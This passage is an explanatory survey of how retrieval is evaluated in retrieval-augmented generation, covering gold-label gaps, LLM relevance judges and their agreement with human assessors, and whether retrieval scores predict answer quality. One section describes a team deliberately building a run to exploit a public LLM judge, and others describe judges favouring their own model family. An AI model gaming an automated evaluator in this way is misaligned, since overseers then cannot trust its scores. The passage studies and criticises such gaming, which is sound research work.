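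Jonah and colleagues then added up to two more chunks from articles that mentioned the same people or things, which raised the all-or-nothing score from 22% to 46%. They made the same change on 50 comparison questions, for which the basic retriever usually found both sources already, and average accuracy rose only from 0.92 to 0.93. F1 would have fallen for most of these questions. For example, adding two irrelevant chunks to three that already include both gold sources reduces F1 from 0.80 to 0.57.

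Like the all-rules score, the all-or-nothing test becomes very strict as the list grows. A retriever with an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten gold documents would find them all only 35% of the time. A search also fails the test if it misses a document that isn't needed, such as the original Oslo policy.

### Relevant documents that nobody labelled

These scores all depend on the labels, and nobody can label every document for every question. Sun and colleagues' collection has 511,962 documents, so checking each one against all 470 questions would take about 240 million judgements.

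The usual solution is pooling. Several systems search for the same question, and assessors read only the documents that at least one system returned. Zhai and colleagues used pooled labels from TREC for 20 topics and 210,158 newspaper articles, with an average of about 40 relevant articles per topic. They treated every unjudged article as irrelevant, which they called "a strong assumption", but hoped the scores would still be useful for comparing rankings.

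That hope is reasonable if the missing labels affect all systems about equally. A retriever that works differently from those in the pool is at a disadvantage, because it is more likely to find relevant documents that nobody has judged. Suppose a staff newsletter also gives the corrected Oslo date, but no system in the pool found it. A new retriever returns the Dublin policy, the Lisbon policy, the newsletter and two irrelevant documents. The generator has everything it needs for a correct answer, but h is only 2 because the newsletter is unlabelled. F1 is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, which is lower than the 0.67 for the original search that led to the wrong date.

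Automatic methods can fill some of the gaps in the labels. The TREC labels that Clarke and colleagues used were known to be incomplete, so they added documents that matched text patterns for the right answers. On documents that people had already judged, the patterns matched 99% of those that contained an answer, but only 36% of the matches were correct.

A more recent approach has a language model grade whatever the retriever returns. For Cohere's *RCP-nDCG@10*, announced in September 2026, the model grades every retrieved document against the same written criteria, so the newsletter would get credit. But this doesn't count the relevant documents the retriever missed, so it can't give the total needed to calculate recall. Cohere sells search models and has optimized its newest ones for this metric, so their scores on it are weak evidence that they are better than competitors' models.

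Another option, which Schwartz and colleagues tried, is to estimate g as the number of relevant documents in the first 2k results, which is the first ten in the leave-policy example. If the amendment is eighth, the estimate is 4 and F1 is 0.67, as before. If it is fortieth, the estimate is 3 and F1 rises to 0.75, so ranking the amendment lower improves the score.

### Correcting the gold set

Sun and colleagues treat their labels as provisional. Because they had a language model write most of the questions from particular documents, another document among the half million might answer a question just as well. They pooled the results of a keyword search, a vector search and an agent that explores the files with command-line tools, then added the original gold documents. Three LLM judges put each document into one of three classes:

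- required, if it is essential to the answer
- valid, if it is relevant but not necessary
- invalid, if it doesn't help

A majority vote decides which documents belong in the gold set, with a bias towards the existing labels. A gold document stays unless most judges mark it invalid, and a new one needs a strict majority to enter. If any judging run agrees with the original gold set, the process stops and the labels stay as they are. If the required documents change, the pipeline rewrites the gold answer and the list of facts to match.

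The early stop makes the labels stable but also makes errors hard to remove, because a wrong label survives if even one run misses it. If each of three runs had an independent 30% chance of missing a wrong label, it would survive 66% of the time.

For the first release, Sun and colleagues discarded questions that needed correction instead of repairing them, since each question was supposed to have exactly one gold document and a second would make it invalid. They had written extra questions to allow for this. For the remaining questions, three kinds of search found nothing better than the original label. Those searches also supply the benchmark's baseline results, so a new type of retriever is more likely to lose marks for good documents that nobody judged. Submitters can propose corrections, but these take effect only in later versions so that scores within a version remain comparable.

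The "valid" class prevents a penalty for returning a useful extra document, but it doesn't handle substitutes such as the newsletter and the amendment, each of which makes the other unnecessary. If the judges called the newsletter valid, the search that found it would avoid a penalty but still have a recall of only 0.50, because the gold set would still require the amendment and the original Oslo policy. A plain list of gold documents has no way to mark two documents as interchangeable. Scoring against a list of required facts avoids this problem because the corrected date counts whichever document it came from.

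### Counting irrelevant documents

Sun and colleagues report recall and the number of invalid documents rather than precision or F1. They argue that the effect of irrelevant text on the generator depends on its amount, not its share of the total. A search that returns one relevant document out of two has the same precision as a search that returns five out of ten, but the second passes five irrelevant documents to the generator instead of one.

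When k is fixed, a raw count of extra documents has the same weakness as F1, but with a floor instead of a ceiling. The benchmark's questions have about 1.6 gold documents on average, so even a perfect retriever that always returned ten documents would average about 8.4 extras, minus any the judges called valid. The two baselines that return ten averaged 9.0 and 9.3. The count is therefore a poor measure of how well either one searches, though it distinguishes them from the agent, which chose how many documents to return and averaged 2.0.

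Schwartz and colleagues provide evidence for the opposite view. They compared two scores that reward relevant documents and penalize irrelevant ones:

T = (1 − α) × relevant − α × (irrelevant ÷ k)

T without scaling = (1 − α) × relevant − α × irrelevant

For any fixed k, the two versions are equivalent because changing α turns one into the other, so they can differ only when k varies. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers from the retrieved documents and graded them. The version with a raw count tracked the grades less well on scientific abstracts and on single sentences from HotpotQA. Results were mixed on web search passages, and the two versions did not differ noticeably on the other two datasets.

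This is evidence, though not decisive, against using the raw number as a penalty across searches of different lengths. The experiment tested the count only as part of a combined score, using small retrieval models and one inexpensive generator. Sun and colleagues report their count separately.

If volume is what matters, the number of documents is also a crude measure. In the benchmark's collection, the average meeting transcript has about 11,600 characters and the average Slack thread about 3,400, so one irrelevant transcript adds as much text as three or four irrelevant threads. Counting irrelevant tokens would fit the argument better, but it would still treat a parking notice as being as harmful as an outdated leave policy of the same length, even though only the policy is likely to put a wrong date in the answer.

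## Judging retrieval with a language model

A language model can read whatever the retriever returns, so it could count the staff newsletter as relevant even though nobody had labelled it. Evaluators have a model rate each passage, decide whether the passages together are enough to answer the question, or write answers from the passages, which are then scored instead. The table applies four such methods to the leave-policy search, which returned the Dublin, Lisbon and Oslo policies, followed by two irrelevant documents, but missed the amendment.

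| Method | What the model does | Gold material needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Marks each passage useful or not | None | 1.0 |
| Sufficient context | Decides whether the passages allow an answer | None | Sufficient |
| eRAG | Answers from each passage alone | Gold answer | 0.17 |
| LLM-retEval | Answers from the retrieved and the gold passages | Gold documents | No match |

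This search led to a wrong date, but context precision and sufficient context both give it the maximum score because nothing in the five documents suggests that an amendment exists. eRAG and LLM-retEval can detect the error, but only with gold material.

### Rating each passage

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing as an open-source tool. GPT-4o receives a query and one passage, and gives the passage a grade:

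- 0 if it has nothing to do with the query
- 1 if it is related but does not answer the query
- 2 if it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
- 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, whether the passage matches that and how well, and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to output one number as the grade. An evaluator can compute nDCG from the grades, or count passages graded 2 or 3 as relevant and compute precision.

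To validate the tool, the team regraded passages that NIST assessors had already graded for five TREC tracks from 2019 to 2023. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was only 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades, and 0.42 to 0.50 when they merged the grades into relevant and irrelevant. Yet the two sets of labels produced similar nDCG@10 rankings of the competing search systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

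These results are compatible because a system's score averages over many passages and dozens of queries, so many individual errors cancel out. The labels are therefore much better for ranking systems than for deciding whether a particular passage is relevant. When people gave a passage a 2, GPT-4o agreed only about 30% of the time.

Some of the disagreements were probably human errors. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag.

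The 2025 RAG track used a similar prompt with several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request covered several topics, so a passage's grade depended on how many of them it dealt with in detail. In the scores Upadhyay and colleagues published for that track, the same ten of the 46 retrieval runs ranked highest under human and automatic labels. Within those ten, 11 of the 45 pairs were in the opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.51. Six of the 11 reversals were among four runs whose human scores were within 0.003 of each other, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

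RAGAS, the evaluation toolkit, uses a simpler judgement. For context precision, a judge marks each passage as useful or not useful for arriving at the answer. The score is

context precision = the sum of precision@rank over the useful passages ÷ number of useful passages

In the leave-policy search, the useful passages are in the first three places, so precision is 1 at each of them and context precision, their average, is 1.0. If the two irrelevant documents had come first, context precision would be the average of 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, or 0.48. Ordinary precision is 0.60 in both cases. The *ragR* paper notes that passages after the last useful one don't affect context precision. The name is therefore misleading, since the score would still be 1.0 with two hundred irrelevant documents after the Oslo policy.

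The same paper compares a GPT-4o-mini judge with two people on 450 chunks retrieved from an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Depending on the text, the judge agreed with the people on 81% to 88% of chunks, with a kappa of 0.59 to 0.72. The two people agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of chunks, with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.93. On this test, where every question had an answer in the source text, the judge was therefore usable but clearly less consistent than a second person.

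### Deciding whether the passages are sufficient

A set of passages can lack something the answer needs even when every passage is relevant. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging the set as a whole. It defines a question as having sufficient context if there is a plausible answer to it given the information in the passages. The context is insufficient if the passages are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

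In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage that says Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

The definition requires a plausible answer, which need not be correct, so a system can apply the test to live questions, which have no gold answer. This is also why the leave-policy documents pass. They would still pass if the retriever had found the amendment, because the amendment states that it corrects the earlier date. If two documents gave different Oslo dates and neither showed which was current, the context would be insufficient.

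To automate the test, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the passages, instructions and one worked example. They checked its verdicts on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled without seeing gold answers or model responses. Gemini was right on 93.0% of them, with eight errors. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the gold answer appeared in the passages gave the right verdict on 80.9%, though that check requires a gold answer.

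The share of questions with sufficient context can serve as a score for the retriever. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several facts, the judge rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions, even though the passages came with the dataset. This score, like the all-or-nothing test for gold documents, gives no credit to a search that finds five of six required facts. Claim recall, from RAGChecker, gives partial credit but needs a gold answer.

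The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. For others, the model supplied the missing fact from training. One question was which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played in another series, and the passages listed the actresses but not that role. Errors by the judge account for some cases too. The models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, so the sufficiency label poorly predicts whether a given answer is correct.

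For this reason, Joren and colleagues advise against declining every question with insufficient context. They combined the label with the model's estimate of its confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld those. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, however, adding the label to the confidence estimate brought no improvement.

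### Scoring passages one at a time by their answers

A passage that a person finds relevant may be of little use to the generator, and the reverse. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore let the generator's own results determine the labels. Their method, eRAG, has three steps:

1. Give the generator the question and a single retrieved passage.
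2. Score its answer against the gold answer, and use that score as the passage's relevance label.
3. Repeat for every retrieved passage, then combine the labels with precision, nDCG or another retrieval metric.

Suppose the answer score is completeness, with six required facts. The Dublin and Lisbon policies each produce two correct facts, the Oslo policy produces one (the office name), and the other two documents produce none. The labels are 2/6, 2/6, 1/6, 0 and 0, which average 0.17. The four gold documents alone would average only 0.29, because none of them contains the whole answer. With an all-or-nothing answer score, every label would be 0.

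Salemi and Zamani tested which labels best predicted the quality of the final answer when the generator received 50 passages at once. The table gives Kendall's tau across questions for precision, with keyword search as the retriever. The first three datasets contain factual questions, and FEVER contains claims to verify.

| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
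| Passage contains the gold answer | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 | – |
| Dataset's gold documents | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The eRAG paper concludes that the generator is the best judge of the documents it receives. However, the comparison favours eRAG because its labels come from the same generator, gold answer and scoring rule as the result they are used to predict. If the generator can answer a question from memory, every passage gets the top score and the final answer is probably correct too. This raises the correlation between the labels and the final result without any contribution from the retriever.

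The competing labels were also weak. The datasets mark whole documents as gold, and the experiment treated every 100-word passage in a gold document as relevant, even those unrelated to the answer. The judge was a small model, and the generator, T5-small, had only 60 million parameters. The near-zero correlations for Mistral 7B are therefore poor evidence about current judges.

eRAG also can't detect passages that are useful only in combination, or that mislead the generator when it reads them alongside others. The correlation fell as the number of passages rose, probably for this reason. Removing one passage from the full set, as Jain and Vedam do in CUE-R, can detect such combinations.

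### LLM-retEval: comparing with an ideal search

*Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems* (Alinejad, Kumar and Vahdat, 2024) describes LLM-retEval, a method that scores all the retrieved passages together. The generator answers the question from the retrieved passages, then from the gold passages, which a perfect search would have returned. A judge compares the two answers and outputs "Yes" if they match and "No" if they differ. The retriever's score is the share of "Yes" verdicts.

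The three Thomson Reuters researchers used 2,889 questions from NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions with answers of at most five tokens. Their retriever searched about 21 million chunks of Wikipedia by meaning and returned the top 1, 5 or 10. The generators were GPT-4 and ChatGPT-Turbo. Each question had one gold passage, from which the generator wrote three reference answers to allow for variation. GPT-4 was the judge. The last row of the table gives ordinary accuracy, for which the judge compared the same answers with the dataset's gold answers.

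| Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.498 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| Precision | 0.498 | 0.158 | 0.086 |
| F1 | 0.498 | 0.264 | 0.157 |
| LLM-retEval | 0.648 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| Judged answer accuracy | 0.666 | 0.778 | 0.796 |

As k increased, F1 fell by more than two-thirds while the answers improved, but with one gold passage per question, F1 falls because the highest possible F1@k drops as k grows. Recall is a fairer metric to compare with LLM-retEval. It rose with accuracy but much more steeply, so it was below accuracy at k = 1 and above it at k = 10. LLM-retEval was within 0.02 of accuracy at every k.

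Alinejad and colleagues examined the questions on which recall and LLM-retEval disagreed and identified six types of failure. Types A to C are failures of recall and other label-based metrics, and types D to F are failures of LLM-retEval.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example or usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | A retrieved passage has the answer but no label | Where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*: another passage also gives Tulsa, Oklahoma |
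| B | The gold passage comes from a different version of the page | The first Nobel Prize in Physics: both versions name Röntgen, but one counts 203 laureates and the other 206 |
| C | The gold passage arrives with a distracting one | Africa's oil and gas regions: a passage on the Horn of Africa leads to the answer "Nigeria, Horn of Africa" |
| D | The generator cannot answer from the gold passage | A badly processed table, or an answer the text only implies |
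| E | The reference omits a correct answer | Scotty Baldwin's father on *General Hospital*: two actors played him, and the reference may name only one |
| F | The judge compares the two answers wrongly | More common at k = 5 than at k = 1 |

Types A and B are weaknesses of recall, since a user gets the right answer from a search that scores 0. Type C is less clearly a weakness, because the search did find the gold passage, as recall indicated, and the generator added a wrong region from another passage. A generator that ignored the other passage would have changed the "No" to a "Yes" from the same search results. LLM-retEval therefore measures a retriever together with a particular generator, and its scores may change with a different generator.

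At k = 1, recall failed on 500 questions and LLM-retEval failed on 101. At k = 10, the list length closest to those of present-day systems, the counts were 161 and 154, so LLM-retEval had almost no advantage left.

The closeness of LLM-retEval to answer accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears. Both scores use the same judge on the same answers and differ only in the reference answer. If the generator always produced the gold answer from the gold passage, the two scores would be nearly identical for any retriever. The gap of 0.010 to 0.018 therefore mostly reflects how well the generator's reference answers match the dataset's.

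The retriever can also get credit for a useless search when GPT-4 answers from memory. If GPT-4 had memorized who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, it would give the same answer whether it received the gold passage or an irrelevant one. The experiment did not include a run without documents, which would have shown how often this happened.

Alinejad and colleagues also report that LLM-retEval correlates strongly with recall after they correct for recall's limitations. With GPT-4, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.87 at k = 1, from 0.48 to 0.80 at k = 5, and from 0.44 to 0.73 at k = 10. They made the correction by deleting the questions on which recall had failed. The two measures disagreed on those questions, so deleting them was bound to raise the correlation. The lower figures, which cover the full set of questions, describe how the measures relate in practice.

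LLM-retEval is useful when an evaluator has gold passages but no gold answers, because its score is a good substitute for answer accuracy. It also doesn't count an error against the retriever when the generator makes the same error with the gold passage. But the experiment doesn't show that LLM-retEval measures the search itself better than recall does.

### The dispute over replacing human labels

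Retrieval researchers disagree about whether relevance labels from models such as UMBRELA can replace those of trained assessors. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that they can, at least when the goal is to rank systems. They collected the queries for the 2024 RAG track from recent Bing logs so that the judge could not have seen relevance labels for them in training. UMBRELA then graded the results of 77 runs from 19 teams.

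NIST assessors independently graded 27 of the queries. The table gives Kendall's tau between the run rankings produced by human labels and by model labels.

| Metric | Averaged over queries | Within single queries |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The team also tried combining human assessors with the model. In one version, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not filtered out. In another, they also saw its grades and could change them. Filtering reduced the number of passages to read by about 40%, but the resulting rankings agreed no better with fully manual ones than UMBRELA's did. The team saw no clear benefit to justify the human effort.

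UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, and to 263 that they also gave the top grade. For a query about the changes Marius made in Rome, it gave the top grade to a set of clues that described Marius without naming him, while the assessor marked the passage irrelevant. No second assessor graded the same queries, so we can't tell from the study whether the model disagreed with people more than people disagree with each other.

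*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) is a reply that uses the same data. Its first objection is that weak systems, which any method can identify, inflate the overall correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau between the human and automatic rankings was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. Researchers who want to show an improvement on the best existing system need the top systems to be ranked correctly.

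Their second objection is that a public judge is easy to exploit. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered a run designed to exploit one. The team pooled the results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them, compared the best passages in pairs, and submitted them in the resulting order. The run came fifth under automatic labels and 28th under human ones.

Clarke and Dietz also argue that grading a passage for relevance and ranking it are the same task, so a model's labels are the output of another search system. If those labels count as the truth, no retriever can score higher than the judge. A retriever that correctly ranked the Oslo amendment first would lose marks if the judge had wrongly labelled it irrelevant. Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the study that favours replacement, has also argued that the judge limits how high a retriever can score.

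Neither side has strong evidence about the top-ranked systems. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that only 27 queries had human labels and that some of the differences could be noise. Two human assessors might also have ordered the 20 best systems differently. The data support using model labels to separate good systems from poor ones, but give little reason to trust them on small differences between good systems.

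Whether a model's labels are good enough also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, supports using them to compare systems by nDCG@10 or by the rank of the first relevant result, but finds them inadequate for precision@10 and recall@10. It attributes this partly to the small number of relevant documents in specialised fields. The 2024 track did not have this problem, since most of its queries had more than 20 relevant passages. A company's files are probably more like the Brazilian collection.

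One compromise is to accept the model's confident labels and send the rest to people, which is the eventual aim of *LLMs as Assessors* (2026). This requires the model's confidence to be lower when it is wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong labels. When choosing between relevant and irrelevant, the models wrongly labelled 19% to 45% of passages relevant, and their average confidence was above 95% whether they were right or wrong. These models are far smaller than the best judges, but operators may well choose them for cost or privacy.

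### When the judge is also part of the system

A search system can also use a relevance judge to reorder its results. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team in the 2024 track doing this with UMBRELA's labels. Human assessors' grades confirmed that the reordered results were better. But twelve of the reordered systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. The table gives Kendall's tau between the human and the automatic rankings.

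| Systems compared | Original results | After reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The simulation is an extreme case because the systems used the same labels that were later used to score them. Part of the drop probably also comes from the systems becoming more alike, which makes any ranking less stable. The figure for the top five is based on only ten pairs, seven of which were in the wrong order. The inflated scores are harder to dismiss, since an evaluator with no human labels would have concluded that retrieval was nearly perfect.

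A weaker form of this circularity occurs when the judge and the ranker are merely similar. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges significantly favoured rankers based on language models and had difficulty detecting small but real differences between systems. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested ranking models as judges and found that they gave the highest scores to their own rankings, followed by those of models from the same family.

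Teams now openly build on the evaluation method. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that it is "a strict TREC UMBRELA listwise reranker". This is a legitimate way to improve a search, but UMBRELA's labels are then no longer an independent test of that system.

In RAG, the judge can come from the same family of models that wrote the answer. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite evidence that judges prefer text from their own family. Balog and colleagues found no bias connected with AI-written passages in a preliminary test, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Using one family for both roles is common. In the *ragR* experiments, OpenAI models produced the embeddings for the search, wrote the answers and judged the results, although human annotators then checked the judgements. In the GPT-4 version of LLM-retEval, GPT-4 wrote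 both the answers and the references and decided whether they matched. If it misread a passage the same way both times, the answer would match the reference and the error would count as a success.

The recommendations of Dietz and colleagues fall between the two positions. One of the colleagues, Nick Craswell, also co-wrote both 2024 papers on UMBRELA. They suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, but they consider a majority vote of several judges more robust, excluding any related to the system under test, because different families train on much of the same text. They also recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones passage by passage, because similar rankings of systems can hide disagreements about individual passages. Bing, where the method behind UMBRELA originated, regularly checks its model's labels against those of trained assessors.

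## How well retrieval scores predict answer quality

In the leave-policy example, a search that missed one document led to an answer with one wrong date. If poor retrieval always led to poor answers, an operator could choose a retriever by its retrieval score and avoid the expense of generating and grading answers. Choosing this way assumes that retrievers with higher average scores produce better answers on average. A developer fixing a particular bad answer relies on a different assumption, that better search results for that question will improve its answer.

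### Single questions and whole systems

Researchers test both ideas with correlations, but a correlation across individual questions is easy to misread. In this invented example, two retrievers, A and B, each handle one easy and one hard question.

| Question | Retriever | Retrieval score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hard | A | 0.30 | 0.25 |
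| Hard | B | 0.20 | 0.35 |

System A has a higher retrieval score than B but a worse answer on both questions. A averages 0.60 for retrieval and 0.55 for answers, against 0.50 and 0.65 for B. Pearson's correlation over the four rows is still 0.95, because both scores are high on the easy question and low on the hard one. An operator who trusted that correlation and chose the system with the higher retrieval score would pick A, which gives worse answers.

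### Fifteen retrievers and four pipelines

*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of correlation on two TREC collections from 2024. One has 19 paragraph-long report requests, to be answered from more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The other has 55 short questions to be answered from web pages, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business.

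The team built 15 retrieval set-ups from five search methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers. It connected them to four pipelines, all using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

- GPT-Researcher with one query, which searches once and reads the top 50 documents
- GPT-Researcher with three queries, two of which the model writes itself
- Bullet List, which writes ten queries, takes five documents for each and extracts facts from them
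- a LangGraph pipeline, which searches, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again

The answer score was the share of required facts that the answer stated and cited to a document containing them. The retrieval scores covered the first 20 results for the original query. Relevance nDCG used ordinary relevance labels, while alpha-nDCG, which gives less credit for repeated facts, used labels for the facts in each document. The table gives Pearson's correlation over every combination of question and set-up. The team ran LangGraph only on the reports because of its cost.

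| Pipeline | Reports, alpha-nDCG | Reports, relevance nDCG | Short questions, alpha-nDCG | Short questions, relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | – | – |

The correlations with alpha-nDCG are all positive but modest. Squaring them shows that a linear fit to the retrieval scores would explain between 7% and 31% of the variation in answer scores. Relevance nDCG is almost useless for predicting answer scores on the reports but does nearly as well as alpha-nDCG on the short questions. Samuel and colleagues suggest that one highly relevant document is often enough for a short question, whereas a report needs many facts.

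Like the correlation in the invented example, these figures mix differences between questions with differences between retrievers. They therefore don't show that a better search for a given question would have improved its answer.

For the comparison of whole systems, the team first averaged each set-up's scores over all the questions, which left 15 points per correlation.

| Pipeline | Reports, alpha-nDCG | Reports, relevance nDCG | Short questions, alpha-nDCG | Short questions, relevance nDCG |
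|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Bullet List | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 | 0.23 | – | – |

Systems that ran a single search generally did better with a better retriever, though the link was weak for LangGraph. Relevance nDCG predicted quality at least as well as alpha-nDCG in five of the seven comparisons, so these single-search results only weakly support the paper's recommendation to use scores based on coverage of facts over scores based on relevance. Relevance nDCG on the other collection was the best predictor of how well GPT-Researcher with one query did on the reports, at 0.90.

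### How firm the system-level figures are

Each correlation is based on only 15 set-ups, so the margins of error are wide. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.81. The interval is 0.51 to 0.93 for GPT-Researcher's correlation of 0.81 and −0.26 to 0.70 for LangGraph's 0.29, so the two overlap. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the set-ups are independent, but they share components.

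Much of the pattern also comes from the four of the 15 set-ups that scored lowest on alpha-nDCG for the reports: the three based on keyword search, and a neural search method called PLAID-X without a reranker. Without those four, the correlation calculated from the published figures for GPT-Researcher with one query drops from 0.81 to −0.14. The correlation for nugget-based nDCG, which doesn't penalise repetition, drops from 0.88 to about 0.25. Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrower, but an operator choosing between several good retrievers faces that narrower range. The study is therefore better evidence for avoiding a weak retriever than for picking the best of the strong ones.

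A single outlier can also hide a correlation. On the short questions, GPT-Researcher with three queries covered only 26% of the facts when it used keyword search with one of the rerankers, compared with 51% to 62% in every other set-up. Leaving out that point raises the correlation between fact coverage and alpha-nDCG from 0.40 to 0.70.

A correlation doesn't give the size of the effect either. For GPT-Researcher with one query, the line of best fit through the report scores shows coverage rising by about 0.04 for every 0.10 increase in alpha-nDCG. At that rate, an operator would need a large improvement in retrieval to see a noticeable improvement in the answers.

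The citation rule may inflate the correlation, because a fact from the model's training earns no credit unless the model can cite a document for it. Samuel and colleagues also scored the report answers with MiRAGE, an evaluator whose coverage score doesn't require a citation. Those coverage scores correlated with alpha-nDCG at 0.68 and 0.31 for the two versions of GPT-Researcher, 0.46 for Bullet List and 0.21 for LangGraph. Three of the four correlations are lower than before, though their order is much the same.

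The study measures coverage, so it doesn't establish whether better retrieval also makes answers more correct or better at following instructions. Faithfulness seems to depend on different parts of the system than retrieval quality does. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied the components of a pipeline in a factorial experiment. The embedding model, document enrichment and reranking affected nDCG@10 most, while query augmentation and "agentic gating" affected faithfulness most. A team that tuned only for nDCG@10 could neglect the choices that matter most for faithfulness.

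### Better video search, lower coverage

Samuel and colleagues repeated the test with WikiVideo, a collection of 109,000 videos and 57 topics, mostly major news events. They used five search methods, each with and without a reranker, which made ten retrieval set-ups. A model that handles both text and video wrote an article from the top ten videos that each set-up retrieved.

| Search method | Alpha-nDCG | Factual precision | Coverage |
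|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.54 → 0.63 | 81.5 → 91.9 | 89.0 → 87.6 |
| LanguageBind | 0.48 → 0.57 | 84.0 → 94.5 | 89.2 → 86.6 |
| Video-ColBERT | 0.43 → 0.55 | 83.8 → 87.1 | 89.9 → 87.6 |
| OmniEmbed | 0.53 → 0.58 | 88.0 → 91.2 | 90.9 → 88.6 |
| MMMORRF | 0.54 → 0.61 | 94.4 → 91.8 | 88.0 → 88.2 |

The arrows show the effect of adding the reranker. Retrieval improved for all five methods, factual precision rose for four, and coverage fell for four. Across the ten set-ups, alpha-nDCG had a correlation of 0.65 with factual precision and −0.58 with coverage.

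The paper treats this as confirmation that the relationship holds for video, because retrieval still predicted factual precision. For coverage, the subject of the study, the correlation was negative (−0.58), although with ten systems the confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.08. The likely reason is that the events date from 2015 to 2023, so they were probably in the training data and the model could cover most of the facts whatever the search returned. Coverage stayed between 86.6% and 90.9% throughout, which left little room for better retrieval to raise it.

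### Predicting answers to new questions

A stricter test removes the differences between questions before measuring how retrieval scores relate to answer quality. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) did this with 11 retrieval systems from the 2025 TREC RAG track, one per team, and 18 topics. Gemma 3 27B wrote an answer from each system's passages, and each answer's score was the share of vital nuggets it fully supported.

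Two versions of nDCG@30 measured retrieval quality. One used the track's relevance labels, and the other gave credit only to relevant passages that GPT-4.1 classified as containing evidence for the answer rather than just discussing the topic. With the track's labels, Kendall's tau between the retrieval and answer rankings was 0.24, which means that 34 of the 55 pairs of systems were in the same order in both. With the stricter labels, tau was 0.35 or 0.42, depending on which model graded the answers, but the increase was within the margin of error.

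These correlations are much weaker than most of those Samuel and colleagues found with a single search, though tau is usually smaller than a Pearson coefficient for the same data. The choice of systems may also contribute to the difference, because competing teams are unlikely to enter anything as weak as plain keyword search.

Ghosh and colleagues compared each system's scores with the average for the same topic, fitted a line on 17 topics and used it to predict answer quality on the eighteenth. None of their 60 linear models did better than guessing the overall average, and curved models barely helped. The measure of fit was −0.05 to −0.08 in the main test. A model that ignored retrieval and always guessed the average of the other 17 topics would score between 0 and −0.12, so the negative values don't mean that better retrieval made answers worse. With so few topics, the test could easily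 miss a small real relationship.

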